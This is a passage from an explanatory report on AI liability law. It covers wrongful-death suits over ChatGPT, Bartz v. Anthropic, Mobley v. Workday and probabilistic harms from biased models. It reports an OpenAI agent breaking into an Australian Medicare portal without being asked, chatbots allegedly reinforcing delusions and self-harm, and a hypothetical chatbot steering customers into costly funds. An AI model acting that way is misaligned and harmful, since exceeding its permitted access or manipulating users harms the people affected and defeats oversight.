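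On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the second suit, which OpenAI had argued covered much the same ground as the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. In his main example, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, a court might find that GPT-4o encouraged paranoia in a way that caused Adams's death without finding that it caused Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. The claims about warnings could also have different outcomes, because OpenAI may have known more about one of those risks than the other.

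Seeborg decided only that the federal case could continue. But his reasoning makes it harder for either side to treat "ChatGPT causes harm" as a single question. A study of suicide among users would reveal little about violence towards others, which would need separate evidence.

The estate alleges in its complaint that the deaths would not have happened "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. It also describes the chatbot's delusional world as one that he "was more than ready to believe". OpenAI will probably use that phrase to argue that he was already ill. The estate can reply that his readiness to believe made the chatbot's constant agreement especially dangerous.

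The plaintiffs suing over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have to prove what other people would have done. The first seven suits, filed in April, alleged that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also called ChatGPT defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real help. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) says they accuse executives of putting the company's public image first.

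On the claim about the police, the families must show that a report to them would probably have prevented the attack. Officers would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act and do enough to stop the shooter. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California case that made therapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten, a psychologist alerted the campus police. Officers questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational, and he later killed the woman he had talked about. The Tumbler Ridge families will want the Canadian police's records, which might show how officers had responded to similar reports or to earlier warnings about the shooter.

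OpenAI similarly argued in the suit over the Florida State University shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence looks weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI did flag the account.

### What chat logs can prove

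Plaintiffs in older product cases often struggled to prove that they had used the defendant's product. Workers with lung disease, for example, had to remember which brands of asbestos insulation they had handled decades earlier. A complete ChatGPT log records the date and wording of every message and shows how often the person used it. It can also show whether talk of suicide began before or after months of heavy use, and whether the user or the model first raised an idea.

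The Habib family relies on this kind of detail. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias's father says that the words "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Mathias had also written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The shared wording is good evidence that the conversations influenced his thinking, but it does not prove that they caused his death, since many people read the Stoics without coming to harm.

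A chat log can help the defence as much as the plaintiff. OpenAI took the 100 referrals and the history of suicidal thoughts from Adam Raine's chats. Lawyers for both sides can pick out passages from thousands of pages, so a jury may need to see long stretches of the conversation to judge its tone.

Even a complete chat log leaves out most of a person's life. A user who wrote to the chatbot mainly on bad nights would look more isolated in the log than he was. He may have hidden things from the chatbot or used another one too. The log cannot show whether a reply changed his mind or only agreed with a decision he had already made. Friends, teachers and doctors may be able to give better evidence on that point.

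Victims of a user's violence usually don't have the user's chat logs when they sue. First County Bank based its complaint partly on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media. OpenAI has the rest of the record, and so perhaps does the user's family, whose interests may conflict with the victim's.

### Rerunning the conversation with a safer model

To prove but-for cause, a plaintiff has to describe what would have happened with a safer product. When the product is an AI model, an expert can test this by giving the user's messages to a model with better safeguards and seeing how it replies, whereas nobody can repeat a car crash with the same driver and better brakes. If the original model encouraged self-harm and the safer one consistently responded well, the comparison supports the plaintiff's claim that a better design was available and would have changed the conversation.

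The comparison is most reliable for a single reply. In a long conversation, the user's second message responded to the original model's first reply, so it may make no sense after a different one. The expert could have another AI model play the user, but the result would depend on how well that model imitated the user, who can no longer correct it.

Randomness also makes it hard to tell what share of the original model's harmful replies a safer model would have prevented. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expert gives the same message to each model 100 times, and the original gives a harmful reply 30 times and the safer model ten times. If the safer model's ten harmful replies would all have occurred on occasions when the original also gave one, the safer model would have prevented 20 of the 30, or two thirds. If the two models' harmful replies occur independently, the safer model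 would have given one on only about three of those 30 occasions and prevented the other 27, or 90 per cent. Running the models more often cannot show which figure is right, since each run produces only one model's reply.

The difference could decide a case. Suppose an expert also estimates that a safe reply would have given the user a 60 per cent chance of surviving. Multiplying that by two thirds gives a 40 per cent chance that the safer model would have saved him, so his family loses. Multiplying it by 90 per cent gives 54 per cent, and the family wins. The 60 per cent estimate is much less certain than anything the expert can measure by running a model, because it concerns a person.

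Small differences in how often models give dangerous replies also add up over months of use. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one in 3,000 messages is about 95 per cent. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is about 26 per cent. A developer that tests only single replies could judge both models safe.

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these difficulties by proposing a fixed rule instead of a better model. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. An expert could apply a rule to the saved flags, such as ending the conversation and alerting a parent after five serious ones, and find the day it would have taken effect. Repeating the test would give the same result. The family would still have to show that stopping the conversation would probably have saved him, but a jury can more easily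 judge what parents would have done with a warning than how a hypothetical model would have replied.

### When the accident itself suggests negligence

A plaintiff who cannot find out what the company did wrong may be able to rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He did not know why it fell, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and the warehouse owner was responsible for the barrels.

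American courts usually apply res ipsa loquitur only if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, its cause was under the defendant's control, and the plaintiff did not bring it about. The court applied the doctrine generously in *Ybarra*, where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. In California, once the plaintiff has met the conditions, the defendant must produce evidence that it was careful. The jury then weighs that evidence against the inference of negligence drawn from the accident.

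The doctrine can fill a gap in the evidence of negligence, but it does little for a plaintiff who cannot prove what injured her. Everyone agreed that the barrel had hit the man in Liverpool, whereas OpenAI and the families suing it disagree about whether ChatGPT's words caused the deaths. The families would also have trouble meeting the doctrine's conditions, because a language model can give a bad answer even when its developer has been careful, and because the user helped shape the conversation.

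An AI agent that acts on its own is a better candidate. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI was running it and the agency had not asked the agent to do anything. If such an agent wiped a clinic's records, the clinic could argue that software does not break into strangers' computers unless somebody has failed to contain it. OpenAI might reply that no developer yet knows how to prevent every such incident, or that the clinic had left its own system insecure. Jurors would also need experts to tell them how often a carefully supervised agent escapes, because they don't know this from ordinary experience as they know how barrels behave.

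Product liability law has a similar rule, which lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that sound products do not, as when a new car's steering locks. The rule suits the Medicare agent better than the chatbot in *Raine*, because the parents' central allegation in that case is that ChatGPT did not malfunction.

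## Suing for many people through one named plaintiff

Experts charge about the same to test a hiring tool for one rejected applicant as for a million. Suppose an applicant has a sound claim for $100,000. If her case costs $30,000 to litigate, it is worth bringing. If proving what the tool did raises the cost to $200,000, the harm to her is the same, but she would lose $100,000 even if she won, so she has a negative-value claim.

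Lawyers have long used class actions for claims too small to sue over alone, such as a $30 overcharge. When an AI system is opaque, proving a claim can cost so much that even someone who lost a year's salary would not sue alone. If proof costs $200,000 and 500 job applicants split it, each pays $400. In practice, the lawyers advance the money, and a judge must approve their share of what the class wins. Customers who have accepted a class waiver cannot join a class action.

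### What the named plaintiff has to show

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. The named plaintiff must persuade the judge with evidence, usually after some discovery, that the case meets each of the rule's requirements. The table applies these requirements to a hypothetical suit for damages by applicants over 40 who allege that a screening tool gave them lower scores because of their age.

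| Requirement | What she must show | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | The group is too large for everyone to join the suit by name | Easy, since the tool scored thousands of people |
| Commonality | At least one question that matters to every claim has the same answer for everyone | Does the tool score older applicants lower? |
| Typicality | Her own claim rests on the same conduct and legal theory as the others' | She is over 40 and the tool scored her |
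| Adequacy | She has no conflict of interest with the others, and her lawyers are up to the job | She would not trade away their claims for a better deal of her own |
| Predominance | The common questions outweigh the individual ones | Harder, because employers may have used the scores differently |
| Superiority | A class action is better than the alternatives | Few applicants could afford to sue alone |

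A class that seeks only an injunction must show that the company acted in the same way towards the whole group, so that one order, such as to stop using the tool, would help everyone. It does not have to show predominance or superiority, and its members usually have no right to opt out.

Defendants often start by attacking the named plaintiff. If an AI tool never scored her, she cannot represent the people it did score. A man cannot represent women who say that a tool rejected them because of their sex. The two Gemini users who could not show that Google had touched their own data lost before the court considered whether to certify a class.

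Certification matters because few companies will risk a trial against the whole class at once. Either side can ask an appeals court to review the certification decision immediately, but the court may decline.

### One tool for everyone, or a different answer for each user

The hardest modern precedent for plaintiffs is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Three women sought to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees of Wal-Mart. They alleged that women received lower pay and fewer promotions than men. Wal-Mart left most of those decisions to local managers in some 3,400 stores. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the women's claims raised no common question, because nothing showed that the managers had made their decisions for a common reason. Proof that a manager in Ohio was biased would not explain why a manager in Texas had promoted a man.

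If Wal-Mart had used a single program to choose whom to promote, an expert could have tested it for bias, and the result would have mattered to every woman the program had assessed. The Court's opinion supports this with an example from an older case. If an employer gave every applicant the same biased test, the Court said, a class of the people affected would clearly have enough in common.

The argument is weaker when people can overrule the software. Tenants have accused landlords across the United States of fixing rents by using recommendations from the same company, RealPage. The landlords reply that each of them decided whether to follow the recommendations. If they accepted almost every one, the software is a cause common to all their tenants' claims. If they often ignored it, the tenants have the same problem as the Wal-Mart employees, whose managers made their own decisions. Doctors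 and hospitals have brought similar suits over MultiPlan, whose software helps an estimated 100,000 health plans decide what to pay for treatment.

AI can also leave people with different claims where older technology would have given them the same one. A bank that prints a misleading leaflet tells all its customers the same thing, but if it replaces the leaflet with a chatbot, every customer has a different conversation. Even two people with the same savings who type the same question may get different advice, because a chatbot's wording is partly random. A judge who would have to read 50,000 conversations to find out which customers the bank misled will probably refuse to certify the class.

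This is a new obstacle only where the bank used to treat everyone alike. Human advisers also say different things to different customers, so a class action over their advice would have faced the same problem. Variation is also an obstacle only if it matters to the claim. In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, subscribers had used Claude for different purposes, but the complaint was about usage multiples that Anthropic had advertised to all of them.

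Lawyers can therefore improve their chances by choosing a claim that does not depend on what the system decided. Massachusetts forbids employers to make applicants take a lie detector test. In *Baker v. CVS*, an applicant to the pharmacy chain argued that its video interviews broke this law because software assessed candidates' honesty, among other things. On that theory, everyone who sat the interview had the same claim, including people who did well. Suits under the Illinois biometric privacy law work similarly, since the violation is scanning a face without consent, whatever the company does with the scan.

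Software can sometimes do the individual sorting as well. Suppose a hospital's AI tool missed early cancers because its developer had been careless. If the hospital kept the scans, an expert could run them all through a reliable tool and list the patients whose cancers it detects, without a specialist having to study each file from scratch. This should work better than rerunning a chatbot conversation with a safer model, because a scan, unlike a user's messages to a chatbot, doesn't depend on the software's earlier output. The court would still have to determine how the delay in diagnosis affected each patient.

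That last difficulty is why the families suing OpenAI over deaths and psychosis have not formed a class. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, who had inhaled different amounts and developed different diseases or none. Their interests also conflicted, because those already sick wanted generous payments immediately, while the others needed the money to last. Users of GPT-4o differ at least as much, so a California judge is coordinating the families' separate suits.

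### Claims about training and claims about outputs

A developer can face one claim that is suitable for a class action and another that isn't. Authors who sue over the training of a model have to show that the developer copied their books. If the developer kept the files or a list of them, a computer can match the titles to their copyright owners.

Authors who object to what the model writes would find it much harder to sue as a group. A model is more likely to have memorised a famous novel that appears all over the internet than an obscure one, and many authors in the group would have no infringing output to show. Some outputs will be close copies and others loose imitations, so a court would have to compare each with the original. The developer may also have a better defence when the user worked hard to get round its safeguards.

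The difference goes beyond copyright. A developer makes its decisions about design, data and testing once, and they affect everyone downstream, while what happens later depends on thousands of businesses and millions of users. A law that makes the developer responsible for bias in its product therefore makes class actions easier, even if legislators didn't consider procedure. Colorado's 2024 act gave developers a duty of this kind, but only the attorney general could have enforced it, so no class could have sued under it.

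Moving responsibility towards the developer can be unfair. An employer that sets up a sound tool badly deserves most of the blame, even though a class action against the developer may be easier to certify.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The largest success so far for a class suing an AI developer came from a claim about conduct that preceded training. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. After Judge William Alsup's ruling on fair use in June 2025, only the claim over Anthropic's library of pirated books survived, so the case did not depend on what Claude had learned from a book or whether it could repeat any of it.

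Alsup certified the class in July. It covered anyone who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a registration with the US Copyright Office. The registration had to date from within five years of publication, and from either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

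These conditions allowed the lawyers to use public records to resolve what would otherwise have been hundreds of thousands of small ownership disputes. They also excluded many people. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the final list had about 482,000 works, because many files were duplicates and many books were unregistered. Alsup left out a third pirate collection, Books3, whose records were too poor to identify the books reliably. Authors outside the class got nothing from the case but kept any claims they had.

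Copyright law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, with rare exceptions, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, damages would range from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification and complained of the pressure to settle. A trial was due in December 2025, but in August the two sides told the court they had reached a deal.

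Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees. Authors generally share the payment for a work with their publishers. Alsup refused to approve the deal until the lawyers had produced a final list of books and a clear procedure for claims, then gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Anthropic must pay in four installments, the last due by September 2027. In return, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed books, but they can still sue over anything Claude writes.

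For most of these authors, $3,000 was far more than they could have won alone, since a single copyright suit against a large company can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But they had a list of files, a public register of owners and damages fixed by statute. Few other groups have these advantages, and people whom an algorithm has turned down for a loan have none of them.

### Authors who wanted more than the class could get

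A class settlement pays every member roughly the same amount, so people with strong claims may do better by leaving the class. In December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued a group of AI companies and chose not to bring a class action. In their complaint, they pointed out that $3,000 was only 2 per cent of the $150,000 maximum, and argued that class settlements let AI companies buy off valuable claims cheaply.

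The writers had sued all the companies together, which would have let them spread the cost of discovery and experts across several defendants. In 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that they must sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. Federal rules allow a plaintiff to join defendants only if the claims against them arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and share a question of law or fact. Companies accused of copying the same books usually say that each acted alone.

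The writers can still use the same lawyers and much of the same research, but they now face six sets of motions and six requests for training records, with no class to share the cost. A bestselling author with a promising claim to $150,000 per book can manage that, but a poet who sold 400 copies is better off with Anthropic's $3,000.

### Class members who lost nothing

After *TransUnion*, every member of a class must have a concrete injury to receive damages in federal court. The Supreme Court did not say whether the judge must remove uninjured people before certifying the class or can do so later. It took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*. Labcorp, a medical testing company, had installed touchscreen check-in kiosks that blind people could not use by themselves. Blind patients sued under a California law that provides at least $4,000 for each violation. Labcorp objected that the class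 included people who had never wanted to use a kiosk and had checked in at the desk.

In June 2025 the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. The trial judge had changed the class definition during the appeal, so it was unclear which version the Court would be reviewing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have held that federal judges cannot certify a damages class that includes uninjured people, because including them raises the stakes and can force a company to settle.

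An example illustrates his concern about numbers. If a class has 100,000 members who each claim $4,000, the company faces claims of $400 million, and if 30,000 of them lost nothing, $120 million of that is pressure the plaintiffs have no right to apply. But a judge often cannot tell who was injured until the evidence is in, and requiring certainty at the start would favour companies that hold the only records showing who was.

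Appeals courts still disagree about when a class can include people who suffered no injury. In 2018 the court for New England rejected a class of drug buyers because about a tenth of them were uninjured and the plaintiffs had no workable way to identify them. In 2022 the court for the western states ruled that a class can sometimes include more than a few uninjured people. The 2022 ruling matters for AI because many developers are based in California and plaintiffs often sue there.

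The issue hardly arose in *Bartz*, since Anthropic had copied every book on the list. It is much more serious in hiring cases. If 200 people apply for one job, at least 199 will be rejected even if the software is fair, so most members of a class of rejected applicants cannot easily show that they lost the job because of bias.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: who answers for the software

Most of these problems have come up in the case that Derek Mobley brought in February 2023 against Workday, whose customers include about two thirds of the 500 largest American companies. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his CV lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he was turned down for at least 100 jobs that he applied for through Workday's platform. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract in a role with nearly identical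 requirements.

He first had to show that discrimination law applied to a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to make Workday an "employment agency", according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. His new complaint argued that Workday was its customers' agent. In July, Lin agreed that this was plausible. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

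Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it a traditional part of an employer's job, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that employers who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that unless the vendor was liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be.

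Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, a company that ran pension plans for employers had allegedly used tables that gave men higher payments than women. An appeals court held the company liable as the employers' agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employers a program that did the calculation. But she thought a vendor whose software only applies the employer's own criteria was no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

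Lin did not accept that Workday had meant to discriminate, so Mobley's case rests on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The ruling on agency made it realistic to sue for a large group, because applicants could bring one case against Workday instead of thousands against its customers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley in court. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Congress had also given applicants the right to sue, and Mobley's case continued.

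### How 15,000 people joined

People cannot bring a federal age discrimination claim as a class action under Rule 23. The statute borrows its procedure from wage law, so they have to opt in to a collective action instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. To qualify, a person must have had their application scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, and the result must have been either an automatic rejection or something less than a recommendation to the employer.

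Workday said that its customers could switch the AI features on or off, and that the effects would differ between employers. Lin answered that the group's definition already excluded applicants to employers that had not switched them on. She also rejected the objection about uneven effects, because a national company's promotion policy may also do more harm in some regions than in others. In her view, whether the system disadvantaged older applicants overall was a question with one answer for the whole group.

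Workday also said that many applicants were not qualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin replied that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer even if she would not have been hired anyway. That injury is enough to ask for an injunction, but Lin suggested that the court could decide damages person by person after ruling on whether the system was unlawful. This approach avoided much of the dispute in *Labcorp* for now.

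The decision was a limited victory for Mobley. At this stage he only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and did not have to show that common questions predominated. The decision's only effect was that people would receive a notice, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the group after discovery. She also left the two sides to work out what counted as a recommendation. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it was not obvious whether a "good" counted.

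Finding the members was even harder. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not think the breadth of the alleged discrimination was a reason to notify nobody. But applicants did not know which employers had used the AI. Under a plan before the court in August 2025, an administrator would first check whether the employers an applicant named had used the AI features. If she then joined, those employers would learn her name, which might well deter someone still looking for work.

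The two sides finished the plan in December 2025, and people had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people did. If even ten million were eligible, about 0.15 per cent of them joined. An opt-out class action would have included all ten million except those who asked to leave. Because people who do nothing are usually included in a class action but not in a collective one, the choice of procedure can matter more to the size of a case than the number of people harmed.

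### Trouble with the evidence

The adequacy of a plaintiff's lawyers is often a formality, but in January 2026 it put this case at risk. A week before their request for class certification was due, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October, but they had not subpoenaed any of those customers. They also seemed to have left volumes of documents unopened for months. Lin said the evidence strongly suggested that they had been "asleep at the wheel" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). She questioned whether they could represent what might be hundreds of millions of people, but accepted that Workday was still handing over documents and that some extension was probably justified.

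The lawyers disputed her criticism. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that they told her they were in serious talks about joining the case with the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, and others. The episode shows a weakness of enforcement through class actions. Lawyers who take on a case of this size risk their own time and money, and the people they represent have no practical way to supervise them. A judge can supervise them, but may not learn of a problem until a deadline approaches.

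The plaintiffs then lost an important dispute about evidence when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), she found that Workday lacked the control over the data that the rules require, because its contracts say the customers own it. A year earlier, when considering how to send out notices, Lin had thought that Workday could probably get the data, because its contracts made an exception for court orders.

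Beeler also let Workday withhold the data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it. Workday publicly says that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. To check that claim, applicants must run their own tests, with data they have to collect from employers one by one.

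On 6 March Lin ruled for the plaintiffs that the federal age discrimination act lets job applicants, not only existing employees, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive points out that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. In July Lin refused to allow Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Members of a large group share the risk of losing as well as the cost of the experts, so a later appeal could still end the federal age claim for all 15,000 people at once.

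In June, Lin let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law even for people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let proceed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of illness or disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had not added properly. The ruling on California law could greatly help a nationwide class, because judges often refuse to certify one when they would have to apply the different laws of 50 states. A state-law claim also offers a way to bring age discrimination claims under Rule 23.

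### The fight over certification

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify opt-out classes. They allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because the AI learns what a good candidate looks like from employers' existing staff. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

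That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who applied 100 times would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Mobley's record is therefore striking, but it doesn't prove that the software is to blame. Some people apply for jobs they are far from qualified for, and among the millions who use Workday, a few will be very unlucky. To prove its case, his side has to compare how the software treated different groups.

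Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes. The plaintiffs are challenging three features: Candidate Skills Match, one that rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also says that recruiters made every decision, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday had acted as an agent. In effect, Workday is arguing that the hiring decisions were as separate as those of Wal-Mart's thousands of managers, rather than the result of one algorithm.

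In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. Those people describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what had caused the rejections.

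The comparison between employers that used the AI features and those that did not is weaker than it looks, because people joined the case after repeated rejections and would report them from both groups. The useful comparison is between the scores that older and younger applicants received from the same tool. But the figures do weaken any argument that a long run of rejections is itself a sign of biased AI, since most of the employers counted were not using the features.

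The missing data on age is a more serious problem. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation dates could be used to estimate ages where employers had not recorded them. If the plaintiffs have no such estimates by the time she rules, they will be asking her to find that a question has a common answer without showing how they would prove it. They are partly responsible for the gap, because they were so slow to send subpoenas. The rest of it arises because Workday runs the software, hundreds of separate employers own the records, and an applicant sees only a rejection email.

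Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she certifies the classes, Workday will face claims on behalf of millions of people, including those who have never heard of the case. If she refuses and breaks up the collective as well, Mobley and the other named plaintiffs can continue their own claims. Each of the 15,000 would have to decide whether to sue alone, which would start with a subpoena to find out whether the software had ever scored them.

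## Harms that can be shown only for a group, or that fall on everyone

A job applicant might never learn whether she was rejected because of biased software, even if Workday and its customers handed over every record. The records could show that a tool rejected more older applicants than a fair tool would have, but not which of those applicants the fair tool would have accepted. In other cases, each person's share of the harm is too small to measure, or the harm falls on the whole public.

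### When nobody can say which people lost out

Suppose the law requires a brokerage to put its customers' interests first, but its chatbot favours funds that earn the brokerage more. The chatbot steers 5,000 customers into an expensive fund, and each pays $2,000 more in fees than in a cheaper fund. Experts estimate that an unbiased chatbot would have recommended the expensive fund to 4,000 of them anyway, because it had features they wanted. The bias therefore cost 1,000 customers $2,000 each, or $2 million in total.

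This is a probabilistic wrong, because the statistics prove that the brokerage harmed some of the 5,000 customers but not which ones. Each customer has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the 1,000 who were harmed, so none could meet the "more likely than not" test. A court could apply one of three rules.

| Rule | Each customer receives | The brokerage pays |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | $0 | $0 |
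| Full recovery | $2,000 | $10 million |
| Proportional recovery | $400 | $2 million |

Suppose the brokerage earned an extra $1.5 million from the 1,000 sales. If no buyer can recover, cheating is profitable. If every buyer recovers in full, the brokerage pays five times the harm it caused, so it might stop recommending the fund even to people who want it. If every buyer recovers a proportional share, the brokerage pays for exactly the harm it caused, but each real victim gets back only a fifth of her loss, and 4,000 other people receive $400 each for a loss they would have had anyway.

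The ordinary standard of proof can also make the brokerage pay too much. If 3,000 of the 5,000 customers were victims, every customer could show a 60 per cent chance of having been harmed and recover in full, so the brokerage would pay $10 million for $6 million of harm.

### Why a fair model may not identify the victims

An expert could try to identify the 1,000 by giving every customer's messages to an honest chatbot, but randomness would cause the same problem as it does when rerunning a ChatGPT user's conversation with a safer model.

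Even a system with no randomness presents the problem of model multiplicity, which *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes as the existence of many plausible models for the same data, with no principled way to choose the best one. In the paper's medical example, a patient could be rated low, medium or high risk by equally good models, and the recommendation could be monitoring or intensive care depending on which model is used. A job applicant therefore proves little by showing that she would have been accepted under one fair model if she would have been rejected under another that is equally fair.

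How much this matters depends on how often good models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million simple models of similar accuracy, using data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. About 52 per cent of people received conflicting predictions. That figure counts a person even if only one of the two million models disagreed with the rest, so it is a poor guide to how uncertain a typical case is.

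*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of a tool used in Catalan prisons, found much more agreement. All 78 models it compared made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo think the extra conditions they imposed, such as similar error rates for different groups, may partly explain the agreement. A court looking for a fair replacement for a biased tool would probably impose similar conditions.

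These results are encouraging for plaintiffs with strong applications. If 95 of 100 fair models would have accepted an applicant, she has good evidence that bias kept her from getting the job, but a 50–50 split doesn't show that she would probably have been accepted. The company could still object that its engineers would have been more likely to build some of those models than others. Frohnapfel and colleagues want companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU to give their customers a way to check how much comparable models disagree about each person. Records of those checks would also help courts tell strong claims from uncertain ones.

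Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the good models produces, so that any doubt counts against the institution. A court could do something similar by presuming that a biased tool caused every rejection unless the company proved otherwise. The brokerage's customers would then usually recover in full, because the brokerage can't identify the 4,000 any more than they can identify the 1,000.

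### Proportional liability

*The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (Rosenberg 1984) proposes proportional liability for toxic products such as asbestos and DES. A manufacturer would pay for the proportion of all injuries that its product caused. Courts would hear the claims as class actions and could set payments by a schedule instead of assessing each person's damages. An economic analysis by Stremitzer finds that proportional liability works better than the other rules courts consider, after accounting for courts' mistakes and for companies that cannot pay what they owe.

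Many American courts already award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, gives the example of a patient who had a 60 per cent chance of dying before a negligent doctor made death certain. If a court values the death at $1 million, the family receives $400,000. A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 states had adopted some version of this rule and 17 had rejected it.

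Courts have mostly confined the rule to medical malpractice, which produces odd results. In one of Pressman's examples, a doctor's negligence raised a patient's risk from 42 to 70 per cent, so there was a 40 per cent chance that it caused the harm. The patient received partial damages. In another, a contraceptive device raised a woman's risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3 per cent to as much as 5.7 per cent, so the chance that it caused her illness could have been as high as 47 per cent. She received nothing because she was suing a manufacturer. Pressman would apply the same rule to both cases and also reduce payments to people who now recover in full.

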